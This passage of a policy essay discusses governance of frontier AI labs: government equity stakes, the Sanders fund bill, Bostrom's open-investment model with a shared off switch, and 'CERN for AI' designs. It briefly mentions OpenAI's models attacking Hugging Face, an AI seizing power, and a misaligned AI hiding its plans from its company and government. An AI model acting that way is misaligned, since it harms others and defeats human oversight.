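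On paper, this is stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a body inside the lab can stop a model without proving anything to a court. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. The committee was already in place when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds special shares that carry no profit but let it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Anthropic has described the Trust's other work as advising the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks. The trustees cannot veto a release themselves, and under the original 2023 design, a large enough majority of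 stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Stock market listings could upset these arrangements. Ahead of its own listing, Anthropic prepared to give Amodei and the other founders shares with extra votes. If founders held 10 percent of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would have 53 percent of the votes. That would protect the company from impatient investors and might protect the Trust too, but it would make the founders very hard to overrule if they were the problem. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the public could not learn from the filing what would happen to the Foundation's rights.

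### Altman's 5 percent and Sanders's 50 percent

*Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 he was proposing that OpenAI and the other leading American labs each give the government 5 percent of their equity. CTV News reports that the shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether the other labs would agree, and Axios said a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

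Fortune put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Divided among some 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

Trump warmed to the idea on June 5, telling reporters that making Americans partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that he was discussing voluntary stakes. His officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children (Fortune, 2026). By July, the White House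 had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Sanders wants ten times as much and would make it compulsory. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill he introduced in June 2026, covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until a public fund held half of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the fund. An investor who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent.

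The tax also applies to later share issues. Whenever a lab created shares to pay staff or raise money, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Growth would cost much more for labs that sell shares to pay for compute, which would slow them down even if the fund never voted.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office values his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5 percent of that each year would distribute $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. But half of OpenAI is worth only $426 billion, about 6 percent of the fund, so most of the fund's value would have to come from much larger companies.

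It is also unclear where the cash for the payouts would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. Without selling shares, the fund would depend on dividends. Because it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year to all their shareholders to cover the payouts. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal projections that Lichtenberg cites. The fund could choose to sell shares, but it would gradually lose its half of the votes. Patterson and Mallaby note that Alaska's fund took six years to pay its first dividend.

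The two stakes differ even more in voting power than in money. A 5 percent holder decides a vote only when the other shareholders are almost evenly split. If founders had the extra votes in the example above, the 5 percent stake would carry only 2.6 percent of the votes. A fund with half of every class of shares could block any shareholder resolution, even if founders' shares carried extra votes, because it would own half of those shares too. It could usually pass resolutions as well, since many small shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the other shares weren't voted, the fund would have 56 percent of the votes cast.

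Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government equal representation on each board. The bill is less definite. A commission would manage the fund and take as many board seats as the fund's shares could win. Public directors with exactly half the seats could refuse to approve a release, but they could not order a halt if the managers didn't need the board's approval. Read literally, the bill would also give the fund half of the special shares through which Anthropic's Trust elects directors, so the Trust could no longer outvote the government.

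| Holder | Share of profit | Votes and special rights | What it could stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel | 9.9 percent | Votes with the board, with few exceptions | Almost nothing |
| US government in U.S. Steel | None | Vetoes and one director | Plant closures, moves abroad |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26 percent in 2025 | Appoints all directors; safety committee | A model's release |
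| Anthropic's Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board | Nothing directly; its directors could stop a release |
| Altman's proposed stake | 5 percent | At most about 5 percent of votes; no known special rights | Nothing |
| Sanders's proposed fund | 50 percent | Half of every class; as many directors as it can elect | Any shareholder resolution; a release, if it needs board approval |

An owner of half of every American lab could slow them all down at once, which no lab can do by itself. In Gan's model, that lowers the risk far more than one lab slowing down alone. This would be the best safety argument for Sanders's fund, but his bill probably forbids a coordinated slowdown. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct, and a joint pause in training would almost certainly count. American Action Forum worries that directors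 with identical goals would coordinate anyway. An exception to this ban for safety measures would resolve the conflict, though someone would have to keep the labs from using it to fix prices.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June, before the midterm elections, that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

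### Can the government own a lab and still regulate it?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has warned of AI companies that take on debt, make risky bets and then "demand a taxpayer bailout". According to Quartz's paraphrase, her broader concern is that a government with a financial stake in the labs has a strong incentive to rescue them and to be lenient on safety.

A small stake would probably give the government only a weak financial incentive to go easy on a lab. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $426 million, roughly what it spends in half an hour. It would have a larger interest in a profitable lab even without owning shares, because it already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Sanders's fund would create a stronger incentive. If its value fell by 1 percent, it would lose $70 billion, and every American's yearly payment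 would shrink by about $10, which voters may hold against a regulator. But politicians can also get attached to small stakes. Axios reports that Trump boasted about the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker".

The smaller stake carries a greater risk of a government rescue than its size suggests, because investors may take the stake as a promise of one. Mallaby suspects that this is why Altman offered it. The government previously lost roughly $10 billion on shares in General Motors, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies but doesn't stop Congress from using other money to do so.

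Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it. He points out that the government also buys from the labs, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). One remedy, proposed in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026), is to hold the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and the labs would get no automatic rescue and no protection from liability or competition law.

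This would deal with much of the conflict, but a stake passive enough to leave regulators independent is also too passive to make a lab safer. It would be a way of sharing money, and safety would still depend on the rules.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about political control. He predicts that a government that owned AI would use it to enforce ideological conformity and watch its citizens, which he calls "Orwellian". But the government can already pressure labs without owning shares. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models after an order to keep them from foreign nationals, according to CTV News. Board seats would give the government a less visible way to apply pressure, because a director can do so in a private meeting, which leaves less of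 a public record than an order.

The Sanders bill has some protections against this. The commission would have seven members, no more than four from one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. It would have to publish its votes every quarter. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates. Public directors could also put goals such as worker welfare and public safety above the company's finances without being liable to other shareholders. Those goals are broad enough to justify a wide range of decisions.

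Existing shareholders would lose half their stake without payment, and the Congressional Research Service says they or the companies might challenge the bill's constitutionality. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts would have to decide whether it is one. He argues that the labs built their models from humanity's books, art and code without paying for them. DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled.

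Sanders's argument is a reasonable case for sharing the labs' profits, but not obviously for taking voting power in them. An ordinary tax could share the profits with much less legal risk, and Axios quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston: "JUST. TAX. THEM." Altman's gift would avoid the compensation problem, but it would not be entirely voluntary, because his company needs the government's goodwill to release its products. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move".

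None of these plans gives other countries a say. The Sanders bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence," but it would pay only Americans and let only their government choose directors. Foreign customers might also trust the labs less. Quartz compares this to American suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters to expect other governments to demand similar stakes as a condition of market access, but twenty governments with 5 percent each would own an entire company. A national stake doesn't give foreigners a share of AI profits, though they could buy shares themselves or governments could agree to share the profits across borders.

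### Full nationalisation

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) would go further and have the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, instead of letting them collapse. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they argue that investors could leave because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and have free competitors only slightly behind them. The government would run the research side like its national laboratories, under the oversight of Congress. The computing side would become a regulated utility, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners.

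Waiting for a collapse makes the plan much cheaper. Buying OpenAI at its June valuation would cost more than four times the $200 billion that Congress spends on research and development. Waiting also weakens the complaint about expropriation, since the shareholders would have little left to lose. But the collapse may not come. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, and Lichtenberg reports that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter.

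Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil service salaries and let those who object leave. Given what happened at OpenAI in 2023, most researchers could plausibly leave for Google, xAI or a new company, and the state would then have only an old model and leased data centres. Nationalising two labs would also not end the race with the others. Nationalising them all might end it within the United States, but the government would then control both the army and the country's strongest AI. Schneier and Sanders trust Congress to keep the public labs open and have them work on useful tools instead of AGI. A later Congress could change that instruction, and if every lab had been nationalised, no rival American lab would be left to offer an alternative.

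## Could shareholders around the world govern AGI?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. If the US government took over the labs instead, people in other countries would have no share in them and no vote.

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI and welcome shareholders from all over the world. The host government, probably the United States, promises not to seize the companies. They strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that meet more often and have staff to check on managers. The host government still regulates them, and states add international agreements when they can. Bostrom intends the model for AGI strong enough to transform the economy and national security, but only for the period before full superintelligence.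 He also uses it to argue against nationalisation, because the current system already resembles it.

### The single-company version

In the most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", lists its shares on a stock exchange. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share 1,000, and all three entitle their holders to a share of the profits. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Class B and Class C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties might get the Class C shares. The numbers are only illustrative, but with these voting weights, someone who owned a thousandth of the company's shares, all Class C, would have just over half the votes if everyone else held Class A.

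Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, could own large stakes in the company, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The US government would help the company get far ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy up its competitors and restricting their access to chips. The government could also forbid the company to release a product, or halt development until the company met safety standards.

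AGI Corp would put many of its data centres abroad, so that no government could seize everything at once. Bostrom also suggests a shared off switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to cause a shutdown. The switch is meant to deter the US government from seizing the company, though six worried governments could presumably also use it to stop a dangerous training run. Spreading out the data centres would also give spies more places from which to steal the weights.

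If there are several companies, none gets special help, and the result looks much like today's market. Bostrom doesn't choose between having one company and having several. Competition brings lower prices and faster progress, which is good if AGI is just another useful technology, but if misaligned superintelligence is a serious danger, the leading developer needs enough of a lead to pause.

Wide shareholding could reduce the pressure to race even if several companies were developing AGI. An investor with equal stakes in all three labs of Gan's model would lose nothing when one overtook another, but would suffer the full loss from a catastrophe at any of them. That investor should want the slow common pace, but would need enough votes to make the labs adopt it.

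### Are property rights sturdier than a new institution?

Courts have enforced shareholders' rights for generations, whereas an international AGI agency would have to test new rules when the stakes were extremely high. Wide ownership adds some protection, because many powerful people would lose money if a government seized the company. Bostrom compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts.

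American history gives the argument some support. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, but it cannot override the constitutional right to just compensation that way, and foreign owners can sue for it.

But Washington could pay every foreign shareholder a fair price and still take full control of AGI, because compensation protects owners' money but not their votes. It can also freeze foreign assets in an emergency, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. A rival state's property rights would be weakest during a crisis with the United States, when it would need them most.

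Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more tempting targets than defence contractors, which protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment. Foreign shareholders already have reason to worry about Senator Sanders's bill, which would halve their stakes without payment.

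When Bostrom posted the paper online for discussion, one critic objected that no foreign government could trust a guarantee from the Trump administration. Bostrom replied that international investors still wanted plenty of American assets. This shows that they trust American financial commitments in ordinary times, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Another critic pointed out that property rights are weaker in China, so a Chinese version would be harder to trust. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable.

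### Would rivals who own shares stop racing?

If Chinese investors owned 20 percent of an American company worth $10 trillion, sabotaging the company would put $2 trillion of Chinese wealth at risk. Influential investors in China would then have a reason to lobby for restraint. Their shares would also give them some say in how the company develops AGI. They would have neither a financial stake nor a say in a national American project.

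Foreign shareholders could receive dividends and still be at a military disadvantage, because AGI could help the United States plan wars, break into computer systems and design weapons, and Washington might refuse to export the strongest models. Bostrom accepts that rivals might then pursue their own projects even if they owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect their ownership. He expects shareholding to make those projects somewhat less urgent or smaller. He can imagine rivals stepping back altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked human extinction, but their main reason would then be the danger rather than their shares.

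American companies and banks have so far kept Chinese investors out of AI companies' share sales. Anthropic excluded institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong from its first public share sale in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Several banks refused these institutions' orders because of American rules on the arms trade. The rocket and AI company SpaceX also excluded Chinese investors before its listing in June, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026). These exclusions shut out the investors whose government is most likely to race against American labs.

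### Is worldwide shareholding fairer than national ownership?

Bostrom compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. It is calculated from a curve that shows what share of the total the poorest 10 percent of people own, then the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If $B$ is the area under this curve, the coefficient is $G = 1 - 2B$.

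For a nationalised American project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and that nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a thin triangle:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.042 \times 1 = 0.021, \qquad G = 1 - 2 \times 0.021 \approx 0.96$$

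The Gini coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. By these figures, ownership of a company with typical worldwide shareholding would be slightly less unequal than ownership of a project that belonged to all Americans.

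This result depends heavily on the estimate for stocks, which nobody has measured well. If a fraction $q$ of humanity owns shares, and the coefficient among those owners is $g$, the worldwide figure is

$$G = 1 - q(1-g)$$

If one person in five owned shares and $g$ were 0.8, the result would be 0.96, the same as for the American project. To get Bostrom's 0.92, $g$ would have to be 0.6, which looks optimistic when 1 percent of Americans own more than half of American shares. Shareholder ownership could therefore rank above or below the American project. Taxes strengthen Bostrom's case, because many governments would tax their citizens' dividends and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

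A bigger problem is that the Gini coefficient doesn't measure control. Suppose seven people had 50.1 percent of the votes in a company and everyone else on Earth shared the other 49.9 percent equally. The coefficient for votes would be only 0.50, far lower than either of Bostrom's figures, but the seven could win every vote by voting together. Control of a national project could be just as concentrated. As vice president, Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, until Roosevelt died.

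### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold these votes through a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits. The share also lets them decide who gets the board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't fill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

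The public can buy only Class A shares in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that owners of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. An exception arises if the founders deadlock, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

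Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies paid another $26 billion for shares with no votes at all. Founders who can raise this much without giving up control have little reason to offer votes to people around the world, so a government that wants voting rights to be widely shared would probably have to require it.

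Founder control may protect safety work from impatient investors, but it means the founders and the Trust govern the company and shareholders around the world mainly supply money.

Foreigners didn't have equal access to the profits either. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*, describes a rush of small investors in Singapore. But the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, again citing Bloomberg, reports in *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026) that the banks favoured American institutions and left many European orders unfilled. More than half of about 1,200 institutions got nothing. Those left out could still buy from other investors, but the price closed about 17 percent higher on the first day.

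Bostrom hopes that charities and public funds will hold shares for people too poor to invest. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic put about 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, but that those shares have no votes and the fund is Anthropic's own.

### How Bostrom compares the alternatives

Bostrom compares his model with a national Manhattan Project for AGI, a jointly run laboratory like CERN, and a body like Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose member states held shares. He gives no numerical scores and calls his remarks tentative.

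| Alternative | Where open investment does better | Where the alternative may do better |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Wider ownership; private money; less rivalry between states; the company and the government can each say no | He names nothing |
| CERN | Faster to set up; private money; familiar law; easier to keep secrets | States may be readier to give up their own projects for it |
| Intelsat | Individuals can invest; faster to set up; less need for public money; closer to what labs already do | More legitimate in some countries' eyes; foreign members' profits may escape US tax; China may be readier to give up its own projects for it |

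None of the four strategies would prevent rival projects alone. The clearest advantage of open investment is speed, since Anthropic's shares were trading less than four weeks after it published its filing. But the listing was the part that the company wanted. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz had checked Bostrom's conditions and found that companies were already developing AI, but that strong corporate governance and a government framework for responsible development were missing.

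Another online critic pointed out that adding those missing parts would make the model less attractive to the labs. Bostrom replied that labs would still prefer government investment to closure or nationalisation. He also warns that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or placing officials inside the company. But closer ties to the US government would give foreign shareholders less reason to believe that the company is independent.

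### Rewards for founders and the danger of a takeover

A critic who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the model rewards people for making the world more dangerous. The critic argued that founders and early investors would become enormously rich, and that the model would make their fortunes look legitimate. Based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 240 million shares per founder, each founder's stake would be worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, or $4 billion if they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent.

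Bostrom answered that governments should not retroactively confiscate money from people who followed the rules of the time. He thinks blame is a better response. He also thinks higher taxes are compatible with the model as long as they don't approach 100 percent. One of his examples was an extra 10 percent tax on gains above $1 trillion. That would not apply to a $20 billion fortune, but a government could set the threshold much lower. Taxes can address such fortunes fairly well, but they would not affect the founders' control, because the Class F share has no economic value to tax.

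Other critics said that nothing in Bostrom's model stops a company from using its AI to seize power, or the AI from seizing power itself. Bostrom replied that a rogue AI is a risk under every governance model, and that a government laboratory could attempt a coup too. In his model, either the company or the host government can stop a dangerous system from being built or released, while in a national project only the government can.

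A researcher who works on plans for an international halt disagreed that all models share the problem, because a halt would prevent anyone from building such an AI. Bostrom accepts that his model is wrong for people who want to stop AGI, but he thinks AI is more likely to be aligned than shut down.

Two vetoes are better than one if the people who hold them have conflicting interests. But if the founders want to win the race and the government wants a military advantage, both may approve the same reckless project. And a veto works only on plans that someone submits for approval. A company preparing a coup would hide its plans from the government, and a misaligned AI might hide its own plans from both the company and the government.

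## What does a "CERN for AI" mean?

Bostrom expects worldwide shareholding to be faster to arrange than a research laboratory owned jointly by several states, often called a "CERN for AI". According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the psychologist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested such a laboratory there in 2017. More than a dozen proposals have since used the name for very different institutions.

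### How the real CERN works

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states, including West Germany and Yugoslavia, attended the Paris conference that approved its founding treaty in July 1953, according to the Dutch government's legal database Overheid.nl. The treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), took effect in September 1954.

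The convention limits CERN to fundamental research and bars it from military work. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Each member state has one vote on the Council, which approves research programmes and appoints the director-general. The staff may not take instructions from any government. Members can choose which programmes to join, and they don't have to share information if doing so would endanger their security.

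Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote. In 2026, the 25 member states owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. Germany pays 20.4 percent, the United Kingdom 15.1 percent and France 13.0 percent, which together make up nearly half the money. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia.

CERN has no monopoly, and any country may build its own accelerator. The CERN convention directs the organization to cooperate with its members' national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work.

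### What carries over to AI

CERN's way of sharing costs would suit AI well. An accelerator and a large AI training run both require a huge investment up front, and the amount doesn't depend on how many countries use the results.

CERN's rule that results must be published would not work for the strongest AI models. CERN's members lose little by giving their discoveries away, because a finding like the Higgs boson has no direct commercial or military use. The weights of a frontier model, however, are worth billions of dollars and could help criminals break into computer systems. A joint AI laboratory could publish much of its safety research, but it would have to guard its most capable models.

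A ban on military work would also be hard to keep. A model that helps engineers find and fix software flaws can also help an attacker find them, and the members' defence ministries would want to use it. Equal voting might not last either. Germany can accept having the same vote as Estonia on particle physics while paying 120 times as much, but it would probably want more say over who may use AGI.

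### Three projects with the same name

| Project | Would it build AGI? | What would happen to private labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research laboratory | No | They would carry on and could use its findings |
| Public developer | It would try to | They would carry on as competitors |
| Sole legal developer | Yes | They would have to join it or stop building AGI |

Most of the disagreement about a CERN for AI comes from mixing up three proposals. One is a safety laboratory, which would be useful even if it were small. Another is a public developer, which would need enough money to keep up with the leading AI developers. The third is a sole developer, which would need governments to outlaw its competitors, and this raises much harder questions about who controls it.

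### A laboratory for safety research

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that the world will eventually need a CERN for AGI to coordinate safety research. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that no single global institution does this now. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 is close to Hassabis's idea.

CERN's rules would fit this kind of laboratory best. If it found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their developers, every lab that copied the method would make the others safer too. With CERN's budget, it could pay 1,000 researchers 500,000 francs a year each and still have more than 700 million francs a year for compute and everything else.

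Getting access to the best models would be harder. Outside researchers studying how models work internally mostly have to use open-weight models, which are somewhat behind the frontier. Labs study their strongest models themselves. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suggests that a joint project could let outsiders examine those models through special interfaces or on site, without releasing the weights. He would also have competing companies try to break each other's models, because some of the best people to test a system work for its developer's rivals.

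Labs would still have to want to use the results. They would readily adopt a safety technique that had no downsides, but a technique that delayed a model by a month would have to meet the high threshold that a lab deciding alone applies in Gan's model. Better safety research could help more months of work meet that threshold, but it wouldn't lower it.

### From safety research to superintelligence

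Brundage wants the project to go much further. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to prevent the theft of model weights. Before making AI more capable, it would pool its safety research and agree on how much risk to accept, for example a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Members would wait until then to combine their compute and trade secrets and build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would share it with the world, partly through remote access and weaker versions.

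The order makes sense because a thief who broke into a poorly protected joint project could steal every member's secrets at once. If the coalition also had a large lead, it could slow down when safety work fell behind without an immediate risk of being overtaken.

But no company wants to be the first to hand over its compute. Brundage proposes that one company contribute 1 percent of its compute, wait for another to match it, and then raise its share to 3 percent. Companies could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Competing companies would probably need special permission under antitrust law to work together this closely.

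Brundage presents this as a sketch and says he isn't sure it's the right plan. He thinks the United States should lead the project but that the question of China can't be put off for long, and he has no settled answer on military use. He also leaves open who could sell the results, which is one of the first things a company's shareholders would ask. The coalition would become the sole developer if it got far enough ahead and governments banned others from competing with it.

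### Europe's plans and Europe's money

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, sets out a much more detailed design for a public developer. The design borrows heavily from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would get five to seven years and a lot of freedom over money and partners. CFG thinks the laboratory could justify its cost even if only about one programme in ten reached its goal.

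Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the research. In-house teams would take on work that is dangerous to share or that needs years of collaboration, such as training large models. At least a quarter of the spending on compute and staff would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

A board of political representatives from the member countries would make the main strategic decisions, with advice from two independent expert boards. The laboratory's leaders would run it day to day. CFG prefers politicians to scientists on the main board because it expects governments to seek influence anyway and wants them to do it openly. Companies could advise the board but not control it.

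The founders would be the EU countries and close partners such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access. Members that passed on secret technology could be suspended or expelled. CFG would drop CERN's rule on open results where necessary. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models, license riskier ones to trusted companies and run the most dangerous ones only on its own systems.

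All this would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, according to *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations (CFG). CFG notes that this equals a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. CERN's members would need more than 20 years to contribute that much at their current rate. AI chips last only about four years, so much of the money would have to be spent again.

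European governments have started much smaller. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French president's office in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027. That is about 3 percent of the funding CFG asked for, although the public computing capacity may add considerable value.

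Most of the EU's money is going into infrastructure. In July 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. The call is worth €30 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). In November, the EU announced plans for €50 billion of investment in AI and quantum computing, as CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports.

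A CERN for AI needs more than data centres. CFG had already criticised an earlier EU programme of smaller "AI factories" for lacking a research strategy and spreading its chips too thinly. The programme capped compute investment at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 top chips, when American companies were building clusters of over 100,000. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticises the Commission for using CERN's name for projects that fall far short of it. The gigafactories are much closer to the right scale, but someone still has to decide what to train on them.

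### The bridge powers' dilemma

Countries outside Europe have the same problem. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers". These are countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI talent and resources but can't stay at the frontier alone. The paper's 29 contributors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

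They estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Their chart for October 2025 gives the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. These totals are probably far too low. At $30,000 per chip, the American total would cost about $32 billion, but the blueprint's forecast for American companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone is over $300 billion. The shares may still be roughly right if the count misses a similar proportion of chips in every country.

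A country without its own frontier models must either rely on American or Chinese AI or risk letting its economy and armed forces fall behind. If it relies on foreign AI, the supplier can raise prices, copy sensitive data or cut off access. Anthropic's suspension of its most advanced models in June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end.

Open-weight models are a partial solution, but Abecassis and colleagues doubt that it will last because they expect governments to stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. According to the blueprint, open models lag by three months for some abilities and by more than six months overall, so a country that can accept that lag has a much cheaper option for now.

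The partnership would pool three things:

- **Compute.** The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it. If ten countries split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million and all of them could use the model.
- **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would try to attract them with good salaries, plenty of compute and a responsible mission.
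- **Data.** Most training data is public, but experts charge a lot to label and check it. Members could share that cost and contribute data of their own.

The talent figure is less encouraging than it sounds because it includes people who were born in, say, France or India but have worked in California for decades. It also measures citations, and a highly cited researcher may never have trained a frontier model.

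Even if the members pool their compute, most of the chips would still come from American companies, as the blueprint acknowledges. The partnership would replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign hardware, at least at first. That is still an improvement, because a supplier can cut off access to a model overnight, while chips a country has already bought keep working. The members would also have something to bargain with, since the Dutch company ASML is, as Brundage notes, the only supplier of a machine essential for making the most advanced chips.

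### Could a partnership keep up with the labs?

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the largest training run and the largest compute cluster from past growth. They assume the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold each year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
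| Largest compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten rich countries could afford these sums, but the sums cover only one training run and one cluster. A frontier lab also pays for experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the next cluster. The projections may also be too low. According to the blueprint's notes, Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the figure in the table.

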